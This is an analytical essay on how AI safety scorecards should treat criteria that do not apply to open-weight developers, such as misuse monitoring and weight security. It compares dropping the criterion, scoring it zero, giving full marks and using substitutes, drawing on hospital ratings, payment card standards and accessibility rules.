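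The institute also appears to have left a score out of Gemini's average on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University on which higher is better. Its table shows 0.00 for Gemini on a test of social bias. Averaging all five results gives 0.70, but the published average is 0.87, which matches the average of the other four. Gemini ties for fourth of eight at 0.87 and would be seventh at 0.70. A score of exactly zero on a multiple-choice test may well reflect a technical fault, in which case leaving it out is sensible. But the table should then show a gap instead of a zero, so that readers don't have to recalculate the average to discover the omission.

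### Digital rights and software security

Ranking Digital Rights is a research initiative that scores technology and telecoms companies on freedom of expression and privacy. Its *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020) divides each indicator into several elements, or questions, each worth 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure, and 0 for no disclosure. Under an explicit rule, researchers leave a not-applicable element out of the score and the averages, so it counts neither for nor against the company. The initiative's current *Methods & Standards* keeps this rule.

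The rule is necessary because the index covers very different businesses. The 2020 edition was designed for 14 digital platforms and 12 telecoms companies. Two indicators, on managing networks and shutting them down, apply only to telecoms companies, and two others, on encrypting private messages and securing accounts, apply only to platforms. Marking down a search engine for having no policy on mobile network shutdowns would make little sense.

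Researchers have to keep "not applicable" separate from "no disclosure found" because the choice can change a score substantially. If a company earns 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0 on an indicator's five elements, its average is 50. If a researcher marks one of the zeros "not applicable", the average rises to 250 ÷ 4 = 62.5, although the company has disclosed nothing more. A lenient researcher can therefore raise a company's score as much as a real improvement in disclosure would.

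The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a similar problem with software. Its Scorecard tool runs a list of checks on open-source projects and gives each project a total out of 10. OpenSSF is open about the choices behind the total, including which checks to leave out, how much each one matters and how to calculate the score. It suggests that people who need a particular property, such as a project not being abandoned, look at the result for that check instead of relying on the total. The same advice holds for AI scorecards. Someone who wants to know whether a developer monitors misuse should look at the result for that criterion, because the total hides a "not applicable".

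### Hospital star ratings

The longest and best-studied use of this rule is in American hospital ratings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older people, has rated hospitals from one to five stars since 2016. Many hospitals treat too few patients with some conditions for CMS to measure their results reliably, so they have no scores on some measures.

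The current method, set out in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), spreads freed weight in both of the ways described above. CMS puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting the national average and dividing by the standard deviation, which reflects how much hospitals vary. It then sorts the measures into five groups. Mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience count for 22% each, and timely and effective care for 12%. Within a group, CMS averages whatever measures the hospital has, so the weight of a missing one stays in the group. If a whole group is missing, CMS divides its weight among the other groups in proportion to their weights. A hospital without a safety score has 78% of the weight left, so the other three large groups each rise to 22 ÷ 78 = 28.2% and timely care rises to 15.4%.

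At a CMS briefing on the hospital ratings, transcribed by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), one questioner objected that small hospitals consistently do better on patient experience and often have too few patients for the outcome measures. Redistributing the weight of the missing measures makes patient experience count for more at those hospitals, which puts hospitals scored on every measure group at a disadvantage.

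The pattern of hospital ratings fits this objection. *Associations between hospital characteristics, measure reporting* (DeLancey, Softcheck, Chung and colleagues, 2017) found that specialty hospitals and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were more likely to get high ratings. DeLancey said in the interview *Hospitals With Rigorous Quality Improvement Programs Penalized In Star Ratings* (2017) that these hospitals reported about half the measures on average, while academic and community hospitals reported nearly all of them and received disproportionately low ratings.

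A later analysis found a similar pattern after CMS changed its formula. According to SullivanCotter's *CMS Star Ratings Disproportionately Benefit Specialty Hospitals Data Show* (2018), rated specialty hospitals reported an average of 27.2 of the 57 measures, while major teaching hospitals reported 51.4. Healthcare Dive reports that 45 of 74 specialty hospitals (61%) received five stars, compared with 15 of 172 major teaching hospitals (9%).

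These comparisons don't show how much of the gap came from the missing measures. Specialty hospitals may provide better care in the few services they offer. DeLancey also pointed to surveillance bias, in which hospitals that search harder for complications find more of them and so look worse. CMS replied to its critics that the method was not designed to favour any type of hospital, and that the star ratings correlated strongly with performance on the individual measures. That correlation doesn't answer the objection, because a hospital can do well on every measure it reports without reporting the harder ones.

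In response, CMS has since 2021 sorted hospitals into peer groups by whether they have at least three measures in three, four or all five measure groups. It awards stars by comparing each hospital only with others in its peer group, and still redistributes the weight of missing measure groups.

In *Calculation of Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings*, Gettel, Bagshaw and colleagues (2024) took the 3,076 hospitals that received a rating from the January 2023 data and calculated each one's stars twice, once against all hospitals and once against its peers, keeping everything else the same. Comparing hospitals with their peers changed the rating for 585 of them (19%), with 517 gaining one star and 68 losing one. The table shows the share of hospitals at the top and bottom of the scale under each method, calculated from their figures.

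| Groups with at least three measures | Hospitals | Five stars against all hospitals | Five stars against peers | One star against all hospitals | One star against peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 194 | 16% | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Four | 462 | 23% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| Five | 2,420 | 7% | 15% | 9% | 8% |

When CMS's method compares all hospitals together, those with four measure groups are about three times as likely to get five stars as those with all five. When hospitals were compared within peer groups instead, every rating that changed went up for hospitals with all five measure groups and down for those with four. This could happen because redistribution favours hospitals with gaps, or because those hospitals are better. Gettel and colleagues did not test which method is more accurate. Several of them also develop the ratings for CMS, so they are not neutral judges of whether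 peer groups are an improvement.

When the National Quality Forum reconvened a panel of outside experts in 2020 to discuss the plan, they did not generally agree on sorting hospitals by how many groups they report. One problem is that hospitals with the same number of groups may have different ones. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) counted 14 combinations among hospitals with missing groups. A hospital can lack any one of the five groups, or two of them in nine permitted combinations. CMS does not publish a hospital's peer group because of a concern that it might confuse patients, according to the Quality Reporting Center.

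Peer grouping also matters less than some other technical choices. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings* (2022) tested alternatives to the 2021 method on 3,339 hospitals. Using a different but reasonable way to put the measures on a common scale changed the star ratings of 55% of the hospitals, nearly three times the share that changed with peer grouping. A rater who handles missing criteria correctly may still produce a ranking that is unstable for other reasons.

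**Dropping a criterion can also remove a penalty tied to it.** CMS worried that some hospitals were getting five stars despite poor safety, so in 2026 it limited hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety to four stars. From 2027 it will take a star from any of them that has more than one. Both penalties apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. Figures in the Quality Reporting Center's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) show that 844 of the 3,203 hospitals with a 2026 rating have fewer, so about a quarter are exempt. An AI scorecard would have the same loophole if it denied an A to any company with poor misuse monitoring but dropped that criterion for companies that only publish weights.

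### Easier criteria

A developer can overtake a more careful competitor if the criterion dropped from its score is hard. Suppose company A hosts its model and company B only publishes weights. The criteria that apply to both are worth 0.8 of the total, and on these A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.60. A also scores 0.3 for misuse monitoring, which is worth the remaining 0.2. A's total is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.58. B's total is 0.60, so B ranks higher even though A did better on the criteria they share.

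This rank reversal happens whenever A's lead on the shared criteria is smaller than ω × (c − h), where *c* is A's average on the shared criteria and *h* is its score on the criteria that don't apply to B. In the example, A leads by 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.3) = 0.07. If A had scored as well on monitoring as it did on the shared criteria, the threshold would have been zero and A would have stayed ahead.

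Some criteria that rarely apply in full to open-weight developers seem to be hard to score well on. In the White House study by Wang and colleagues, 11 of the 16 companies scored 0% on securing model weights. Excusing one company from that criterion would spare it the 0% that most of the others received. The low scores were partly due to a lack of public evidence, but missing evidence lowers a hosted developer's total just as much as poor security would.

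CMS's common scale partly solves this problem. Once the average hospital scores zero on every measure, skipping a hard measure no longer raises a hospital's score just because everyone does badly on it. But a hospital that skips a measure still avoids the risk of doing worse than others on it, and the scale can't show how it would have done. The averages also depend on who is in the comparison. CMS has thousands of hospitals, while an AI scorecard may have nine companies, perhaps five of them with a score on the criterion.

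### Too few criteria

Dropping criteria gives each remaining one more weight, so a mistake in scoring it affects the average more. If all criteria have equal weight and their scoring errors are independent and similar in size, the error in the average is proportional to 1 ÷ √n, where *n* is the number of criteria. Going from ten criteria to five increases the error by about 40%.

When Gettel and colleagues compared all hospitals together, 35% of those with only three measure groups received either one star or five, compared to 16% of those with all five groups. Real differences between the hospitals may explain some of this gap, but averages over fewer measures also tend to fall further from the middle by chance.

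Hospitals with few measures were also more sensitive to changes in method. PatientEngagementHIT's *Are the Updated CMS Hospital Star Ratings Reliable Measures?* describes an analysis for the American Hospital Association that applied the old formula to 2020 and the new one to 2021. Only 36% of hospitals changed rating, usually by one star. Among hospitals with fewer than a quarter of the measures, about one in four could expect a change of two stars or more. The association has a stake in the result because it represents hospitals, but its finding is consistent with the arithmetic.

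CMS sets a minimum for this reason. To be rated, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, reported that roughly 70% of hospitals received a rating in the latest release. A minimum keeps the least reliable scores from being published, but it also means that small changes to the list of measures can determine whether a hospital near the minimum is rated. In 2026, a single new mortality measure gave 404 rated hospitals the third measure they needed in that group. Without it, 89 would have had no rating, and the other 315 would have been in a different peer group.

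Instability is a smaller problem for AI scorecards at present. Even if a rater excused a developer from both misuse prevention and security in AI Lab Watch, 76% of the weight would remain, and each remaining category would count for about a third more. Dropping five FMTI indicators would make the others count for about 5% more. The risk is greater inside small domains. If a domain has four equal indicators, dropping two doubles the influence of the others.

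### Removing a control to raise a score

As the previous section noted, a developer can escape a low score for a hosted control by publishing the weights and closing its service. If it scored *h* on that control, its other scores stay the same and the freed weight goes to the whole scorecard, its total changes by:

gain = ω × (D − h)

Dropping the criterion raises the total if the control scored below the developer's average on everything else and lowers it if the control scored above, so developers whose controls most needed improving gain the most. With D = 0.65 and ω = 0.2, a developer that did no monitoring gains 13 points out of 100 by giving up the ability to monitor, while one that scored 0.9 for monitoring loses 5.

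Keeping the freed weight in the domain reduces this gain when a developer is weak across the whole domain. If the second invented developer had hosted its model without any monitoring, its total would have been 0.52. Publishing the weights and closing the service would then raise its total to 0.65 with the freed weight spread over the whole scorecard, but only to 0.56 with the weight kept in the deployment domain, because its usage policy also scored low.

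Hospitals and digital platforms have much less room to make a criterion inapplicable by choice. CMS told hospitals in the 2026 briefing that they generally can't choose which measures it collects data for, and that when they lack a score, it is usually because they had too few patients. A search engine company won't change its line of business to avoid a question about encryption. These precedents therefore give more support to dropping criteria that don't fit an organisation's circumstances than to dropping those a developer made inapplicable by its own choice.

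The incentive is probably weak in practice, because the decision to publish weights affects a company's whole business and is unlikely to depend on a few points on a scorecard.

### Why a rater might still drop criteria

The main argument for the rule is that developers shouldn't lose marks for failing to do the impossible, such as closing the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy. If the rest of the scorecard covers testing, incident reporting and governance, D shows how well the developer did what it was able to do. It also distinguishes careful open-weight developers from careless ones, since any difference in their scores comes from work they could have done.

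That is a narrower question than how safe the released model is. A developer could do everything in its power after publication, earn a D of 0.9, and still have released a model that anyone can misuse without being observed. The rule therefore still needs the separate criterion on the release decision proposed in the previous section. It also works better for comparing open-weight developers with each other than with companies that host their models, because open-weight developers are usually missing the same criteria.

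A rater who uses the rule can guard against the worst results by publishing the share of the scorecard behind each total. The first invented developer's line would then read "65%, based on 80% of the criteria by weight". If two developers are close and one has gaps, the rater can recalculate both on the criteria they share, as in the Qwen example, and flag the pair if the order changes. Below some minimum coverage, the rater should publish the individual scores without a total. CMS allows a rating on as little as 56% of the normal weight, when a hospital has two of the large groups plus timely care. A rater with nine companies and little data to test the scorecard's assumptions has reason to set a higher minimum.

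## Scoring the criterion zero or giving it full marks

When a rater drops a criterion, the developer's own average in effect fills the gap. The rater can instead fix the score in advance and give every developer the same one. The obvious choices are 0 and 1. Putting them in place of *x* in the previous section's formula gives:

total with zeros = (1 − ω) × D

total with full marks = (1 − ω) × D + ω

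The two totals always differ by ω. Dropping the criterion gives a result between them, and where it falls depends on the developer's average. The table adds a careful and a careless developer to the first invented one, with ω = 0.2 for all three.

| Developer | Zero | Dropped | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (D = 0.9) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| First invented developer (D = 0.65) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
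| Careless (D = 0.3) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Compared with dropping inapplicable criteria, scoring them zero lowers the careful developer's score by 18 points out of 100 and the careless one's by only 6. Giving full marks raises the careful developer's score by 2 points and the careless one's by 14. Both rules shrink the gap between them from 60 points to 48, because a fifth of the total is the same for everyone. None of the three rules changes the order of developers with the same share of inapplicable criteria. The order can change when the shares differ, as they do when one company publishes weights and another hosts its model.

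### What the two scores mean

A developer that only publishes weights doesn't monitor misuse, and it has no service on which it could. A zero can be accurate as a score for the protection around the model, which is absent, even if the developer deserves full marks for its conduct because it didn't skip any monitoring it could have done.

Readers can easily misunderstand either score. A zero for a control that the developer could not operate looks the same as a zero for one that it neglected. Zeros also cap the total at 1 − ω. In AI Lab Watch, a rater who judged both misuse prevention and security inapplicable would limit an otherwise flawless developer to 76%. A zero can also overstate the danger, because a cloud company that hosts the model may run its own filters and close accounts. Full marks can understate the danger, since most readers would take a perfect score for misuse monitoring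 to mean that somebody is monitoring misuse.

The rules also create different incentives. Suppose again that a developer scored *h* on a hosted control, then publishes the weights and closes its service, while its other scores stay the same. Its total changes by:

change with zeros = −ω × h

change with full marks = ω × (1 − h)

If the rater scores the criterion zero, no developer can gain by giving up a control. A developer that scored 0.9 for monitoring loses 18 points when the criterion's weight ω is 0.2, but one that did no monitoring loses nothing, so the rule doesn't deter the developer with the worst record. If the rater gives full marks, every developer gains unless its control was already perfect. The one that did no monitoring gains 20 points, compared with 13 if the rater drops the criterion.

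### SaferAI's scores for containment and deployment

Stelling and colleagues published a score and reasons for all 780 combinations of 12 developers and 65 criteria. Their scale has no "not applicable" option, and a company whose framework doesn't address a criterion gets 0% whatever the reason. Formally, this is the zero rule, but the actual scores show little sign of a penalty for open weights.

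| Developer | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% |
| G42 | 34% | 30% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% |
| Cohere | 19% | 15% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% |
| Magic | 6% | 15% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |

Containment covers the security measures that keep a model's weights from being stolen, and deployment covers safeguards against misuse. Meta scored 10% for containment. Although Meta is known for publishing weights, the criterion applied to it because its framework also covers models that it would not publish. If a model gives significant help towards a catastrophe, Meta promises not to release it and to limit access to a core research team. For the most dangerous models, it promises to limit access to a small number of experts. Stelling and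 colleagues gave Meta a low score because it did not explain how it would limit access or what its protections against hacking would be. On a related criterion, which covers how secure a model has to be at each level of risk, Meta scored 75%, behind only G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi.

Meta listed deployment safeguards such as fine-tuning, misuse filters and staged release, but lost marks for describing them too briefly and not matching them to levels of risk. Open release affected the part of this score that covers testing how well safeguards resist attack. Meta promised such tests only for models "not being considered for external release". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 25% for that part and suggested that Meta explain how the standard differs for models it does plan to release. The request is fair because Meta can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people have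 already downloaded.

Stelling and colleagues explicitly link a gap to open release only once. Their criterion on pausing development includes a plan for withdrawing a model already in use, and Meta has none, "likely reflecting their open-source release approach". Meta scored 50%, as did OpenAI, which also has no such plan although it could withdraw its hosted models.

The other developers' scores also depend more on how much they wrote than on how they release models. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models but scored higher on containment than Google DeepMind, which keeps the weights of its best models private. xAI kept its flagship's weights private and scored 0% because it said only that it had "appropriate" security standards. Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses.

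The two groups of criteria each carry about 4.4% of the total weight. Meta earned about 1.5 of the 8.75 points available across the two, so a zero on both would have lowered its overall score only from about 21% to 20%. Its release policy therefore accounts for little of its low score.

### Fine-tuning and privacy in the FLI index

Public weights count in a developer's favor on one Future of Life Institute indicator and against it on another. Reviewers grade whole domains, so neither indicator has its own score, but the evidence in the grading sheets shows what the institute treats as good and bad.

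The fine-tuning indicator covers whether a company prevents users from training away a model's safeguards. The institute distinguishes between fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where its filters stay active, and a full release of the weights, after which users can disable every protection unless the company has built in tamper resistance. Its table lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for six of the nine companies. The entry applies to the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and to other models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba.

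This is a poor result on a criterion that applies. A tester can fine-tune any open-weight model and see whether its refusals survive, and a developer could in principle release one that resists. However, the institute did not record the result consistently. Google and OpenAI have also published weights for their Gemma and gpt-oss models, but their entries do not cover whether those models resist tampering. A reviewer who read only this table might conclude that the problem affects six companies, when it could affect eight.

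The privacy indicator counts public weights in a company's favour, because people can then host the model privately. The same release can be good for privacy and bad for preventing misuse, and a reader would want to know both.

The privacy table has a mistake that may have hurt Mistral. The row on private hosting has eight entries for nine companies. Read from left to right, the entries fit the release policies of DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI and Alibaba. But Mistral has no entry, although anyone can download its Large 3 model, and Meta has a "yes", although it keeps its flagship's weights private. If that is the intended order, reviewers saw credit that Meta had not earned and missed the credit due to Mistral.

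### Mistral's complaint

Mistral, which came last in the index, told the news site Axios in July 2026 that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The company argued that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add the safety controls that suit their needs. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are the check on it.

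The scores give the complaint some initial support. The three companies with public weights for their flagship models average 0.56 on the index's 0-to-4.3 scale, while the other six average 1.63. To see whether openness is the cause, one can check which indicators in each domain would be harder for a company to satisfy after publishing its weights.

| Domain | Mistral's grade | Indicators | Indicators that public weights make harder |
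|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | 6 | None |
| Safety frameworks | F | 4 | Part of one, on risk treatment |
| Governance and accountability | F | 4 | None |
| Existential safety | F | 4 | None |
| Current harms | F | 9 | Fine-tuning, and in part watermarking |
| Information sharing | D- | 10 | None |

**Risk assessment** covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, independent review and rewards for people who report flaws. A company can do all of this for a model whose weights it plans to publish. It has more reason to than a company with a hosted model, because it can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

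Mistral has not published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published it. Some of what a framework normally contains, such as measures to protect a deployed model's weights, makes less sense for an open-weight developer. But Meta wrote a framework while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models, and it came fourth of the twelve in SaferAI's ranking, just ahead of Google DeepMind.

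**Governance** covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Whether employees can safely report a problem does not depend on whether outsiders can download the model. Mistral has not published a whistleblower policy, and it did not answer the institute's survey, where it could have described any internal policy.

None of these three Fs therefore depends on closed weights. The same is true of existential safety, whose indicators include research and the monitoring of models a company uses internally. Public weights may even help with the indicator on supporting outside safety researchers, because access to models counts towards it.

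Current harms is the domain where Mistral can argue that releasing its weights hurt its grade. Fine-tuning counts against it, and watermarking is harder with open weights. Google's text watermark, for example, favours certain words as the model writes, and someone running a downloaded model could leave that step out. But Z.ai, which has also released its flagship's weights and has the same entry for fine-tuning, received a C- in this domain, while xAI, which keeps its flagship's weights private, got an F. The Future of Life Institute attributes Mistral's low grade largely to poor results on safety benchmarks, which testers can run on both open and closed models.

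How the criterion is scored can explain little of Mistral's low grade. Even generously giving Mistral the same C- as Z.ai would raise its overall score by at most about 0.3, from 0.33 to around 0.6, which is still an F.

Mistral's point about its customers is more persuasive as a criticism of what the index leaves out. If a bank adds its own filters to a Mistral model, the bank's users have a protection that no indicator records. The index also gives little weight to the outside scrutiny that open models allow. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not add filters, and a business can choose suitable controls only if the developer has tested the model and published the results.

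Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That might make the grades harsher for every company, but it would not explain a bias against open models in particular.

### One decision and four zeros

The complaint would be stronger against a scorecard with many criteria for hosted controls. Suppose that filtering prompts, filtering answers, monitoring usage and closing accounts each have a weight of 0.1, and that testing and governance make up the other 0.6. A company scores 0.5 on each control and 0.7 on the rest, for a total of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. It then publishes its model's weights and closes its hosted service. Under the zero rule its total falls to 0.42, a loss of almost a third, even though its testing and governance have not changed.

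This is arguably double counting, because all four zeros follow from the single fact that the company runs no service. For a company with a hosted model, the four criteria measure different things, since it might have good filters but never look at its logs.

The counter-argument is that users really have lost four protections. If each control independently stops half of the misuse attempts that reach it, one control lets through 50% of attempts and four let through 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A company that removes its only control therefore doubles the number of successful attempts, while one that removes all four multiplies it by 16, and a rater would be right to penalise the second company more heavily.

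This holds only if the controls fail independently, and in practice their failures partly overlap. A prompt disguised well enough to get past the first filter may produce an answer that also gets past the second. If all four controls fail on the same half of attempts, together they stop no more than one would, and removing them only doubles the number that succeed. The right penalty depends on how much misuse the controls prevent together.

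A rater can keep the penalty from growing with the number of criteria by assigning a weight to the whole group and then dividing it among the criteria. Stelling and colleagues do this by making deployment measures 35% of the score for implementing safeguards, so splitting one criterion into two would not increase the penalty for scoring zero on the whole group. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, every indicator counts equally, so an extra indicator on the same subject does increase the penalty.

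### Accessible websites and defence contractors

Two well-established standards use the rule that an inapplicable criterion gets full marks. One is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the guidelines, treats a requirement as satisfied if a page has nothing that it applies to. For example, a page without videos meets the requirement that recorded videos have captions.

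In logic, "Every video on this page has captions" is vacuously true of a page without videos, because no video could make it false. By the same reasoning, a developer with no service, and so no accounts, would get full marks for "the developer suspends every account that it finds misusing the model". But it would fail "the developer has a system for finding and suspending accounts that misuse the model". The two criteria describe almost the same practice, so a rater who follows the wording literally can give a zero or full marks by accident.

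WCAG also has no percentage score. A page conforms at a given level only if it satisfies every requirement up to that level, so whether the caption requirement is satisfied or left out, the result depends only on the other requirements. In an AI scorecard that averages its criteria, the two options differ by ω × (1 − D), which is 7 points for the first invented developer. WCAG is therefore a weaker precedent for full marks on a percentage scale than it first appears.

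The United States Department of Defense requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements. In its assessment, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it hasn't implemented. Several requirements concern wireless access, such as encrypting the connection. If the contractor doesn't allow wireless access, the assessor deducts nothing for these requirements, which amounts to giving full marks for them.

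Banning wireless access is a choice, just as publishing weights is. A contractor that bans it gets full marks because nobody can break in through a wireless network it doesn't have, so it is at least as safe as one that encrypts its network well. Unless the department's instructions already provide for an exemption, its chief information officer must approve one before the assessor can count a requirement as not applicable. This safeguard is sensible because an exemption scores the same as full compliance.

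AI ratings have used this rule too, as when the White House study gave Anthropic the watermarking points by default.

### Credit for saying that a practice does not occur

The Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to award points in some cases when a company says that it does not engage in a practice. In the 2024 edition, several companies stated for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues list these statements among the new disclosures that accounted for much of the rise in the average score, from 37 points in 2023 to 58.

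The index measures disclosure, so this is reasonable. A company that uses no human labour and says so has disclosed all there is to know on the subject. It therefore meets the criterion in full, and the rater doesn't need a special rule for inapplicable cases. A company that says nothing gets no credit, even if it uses no human labour, because outsiders can't tell whether it does.

The 2025 edition has more criteria of this kind. Its 12 indicators on acquiring data include how much companies pay for licensed data and what instructions they give to the people who produce data for them. A developer that has licensed no data has no payments to report, but if the scorers follow the 2024 approach, it can still earn the point by saying so.

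A safety rating can't use this approach without changing its meaning. A transparency index could reasonably give a point for the statement "We do not monitor downloaded copies of our model" because it is a complete and honest disclosure, but in a safety index the same statement shows that a protection is missing.

### When the danger remains

Full marks make sense only where the control and the risk are both absent, as with a web page without videos, a contractor without wireless access or a developer without an image generator. Question 4 of the applicability test is based on this distinction.

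A developer that only publishes weights fails the misuse monitoring criterion, because people can still misuse the model. Full marks would treat this developer like one whose model nobody could misuse. A zero reflects the danger better, although it doesn't measure how careful the developer was before release.

Weight security is more confusing, because publishing a model removes the risk of theft but not necessarily the harm that theft could cause. The rater therefore has to identify which harm the criterion is meant to prevent. Theft matters mainly because of what a thief could do with the model. If the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, publication brings about the outcome that security was meant to prevent, so the developer shouldn't get full marks. Full marks would be harmless if the aim is to protect the company's investment, since the company accepted that loss when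 it published the model.

Some security risks also continue after a developer publishes a model's weights. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to leak them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Researchers had earlier found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations and keys to DeepSeek's systems. Both companies publish the weights of their best models, but giving them full marks for security on that basis would have obscured weaknesses that affected their customers and their unpublished work.

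Full marks for weight security are easiest to defend when a model is clearly weaker than others that anyone can already download. Publishing it then adds little to what an attacker could do, which is probably also the reason for the EU Code's exemption. The argument covers only the published weights, and it weakens the closer the model is to the best open one. A leading open-weight developer, such as Moonshot, can't use it.

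## Substituting an equivalent criterion

A rater can also replace a criterion that doesn't apply with one that does. For example, a developer that can't monitor downloaded copies of its model can still look for altered versions and respond to reports of harm, and the rater can score that instead. Let *t* be the developer's score on the substitute, from 0 to 1. The substitute takes over the weight of the original criterion, so:

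total = (1 − ω) × D + ω × t

The three earlier rules are special cases of this formula. Scoring the criterion zero sets t = 0, giving it full marks sets t = 1, and dropping it sets t = D. None of these values depends on what the developer does about the risk. To score a substitute, however, a rater needs evidence about that risk.

For the first invented developer, with D = 0.65 and ω = 0.2, the total is 0.52 + 0.2 × t, where t is the score on the substitute. If t is 0.4, the total is 0.60, which is higher than under the zero rule (0.52) and lower than if the criterion is dropped (0.65). Substitution gives a higher total than dropping only when t is higher than D. If several criteria don't apply, t is the average score on their substitutes, weighted as the original criteria were.

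Giving both developers zero or full marks on the not-applicable criterion cuts the gap between the careful one and the careless one from 60 points to 48, but a substitute criterion can preserve the gap. If the careful developer (D = 0.9) scores 0.8 on the substitute and the careless one (D = 0.3) scores 0.1, their totals are 0.88 and 0.26, a gap of 62 points.

If a developer scored *h* on a hosted control, then publishes the weights and closes its service, its total changes by ω × (t − h), where *t* is its score on the substitute. A developer that did no monitoring and scores 0.3 on the substitute gains 6 points, compared with 13 if the rater drops the criterion and 20 if the rater gives full marks. It can still gain by closing its service and publishing the weights, but only if it does some work on the risk. Each further 0.1 on the substitute adds 2 points, while the other rules give no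 direct reward for such work. That reward could be useful because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models.

### What makes a substitute equivalent

A substitute has to address the same risk as the criterion it replaces. For example, a detailed account of a model's training data may deserve credit for transparency, but it does nothing to stop someone from using the model to plan an attack.

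The substitute should also be about as hard to meet as the original criterion. Suppose hosted developers average 0.4 on misuse monitoring, while equally diligent open-weight developers average 0.7 on the substitute. Open-weight developers then gain an average of 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06, or 6 points, just because their criterion is easier.

Developers must be able to earn scores across the substitute's full range in practice. If every open-weight developer gets 0, the result is the same as under the zero rule, and if every one gets 1, it is the same as giving full marks.

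The evidence should be of similar quality, which is difficult because outsiders can check less of what a hosted developer does. Anyone can test a fixed copy of an open-weight model and repeat someone else's test, but outsiders often have to rely on a hosted developer's own account of how it monitors misuse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends that comparisons between open and closed models acknowledge this difference in what outsiders can observe. Without some adjustment, an open-weight developer can lose points for flaws that outsiders found, while similar flaws at a hosted developer go undetected.

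### Compensating controls in the payment card standard

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets out how businesses that handle payment cards must protect card data, and it includes a detailed substitution rule. A business that can't meet a requirement, often because it depends on an old system it can't update, may instead use a compensating control, a different safeguard against the same risk.

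WithPCI, an unofficial online copy of the standard, gives the main conditions. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. SecureTrust, a security company, adds that the control must be proportionate to the extra risk.

The "above and beyond" condition prevents double counting. A compensating control can't be something the standard already requires of the business. A rater needs the same condition. In the first invented scorecard, the developer scored 0.8 on testing for dangerous capabilities, which already has a weight of 0.5. If the rater reused that score as the substitute for misuse monitoring, the total would be 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.68. That is higher than if the rater had dropped misuse monitoring, even though the rater has learned nothing new about the developer.

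PCI DSS also requires a business to fill in a worksheet that documents the constraint and defines the control, as WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet* shows. An assessor who helped design a control can't assess it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council, and a business can't use a compensating control to make up for a requirement it missed in the past. The rule about the past matters even more for open weights, because a safeguard that a developer adds later doesn't reach the copies people already have. A rater should therefore score a model's built-in safeguards as they were on the day of release. Work that continues after release, such as handling incident reports, can earn credit whenever the developer does it.

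Open-weight developers might not qualify for a compensating control. PCI DSS requires a legitimate technical or business constraint, and *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council by O'Connor and Bloomfield, says that poor planning and convenience to please customers don't count. A developer that publishes weights because its customers want them would have a weak case. The standard's other option, the customised approach, fits better because it doesn't require a constraint. A business can meet a requirement's objective by its own method, but it has to show that the method works.

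The requirement for a similar level of defence is hard to meet, because nothing a developer can do after publishing the weights protects against misuse as well as good monitoring of a hosted service. PCI DSS would not allow a weaker substitute, but a scorecard can allow one for partial credit. For example, if a rater believes that perfect tracking of altered models provides half as much protection as perfect monitoring, the rater can cap t at 0.5. The cap makes sense if the criterion measures protection. If it measures how conscientious the developer is, a developer that does everything it can should be able to earn a 1.

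### Substitutes for the four example criteria

| Original criterion | Substitute | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring on an API | Tracking altered versions of the model and handling incident reports | Private use that nobody reports |
| Jailbreak robustness | Testing dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed | How easily an ordinary user can get past the safeguards |
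| Usage-based enforcement | Enforcing the licence and requesting takedowns | Users who are anonymous or beyond the reach of a court |
| Security of the weights after release | Security before release and a documented release decision | Dangers that people discover after release |

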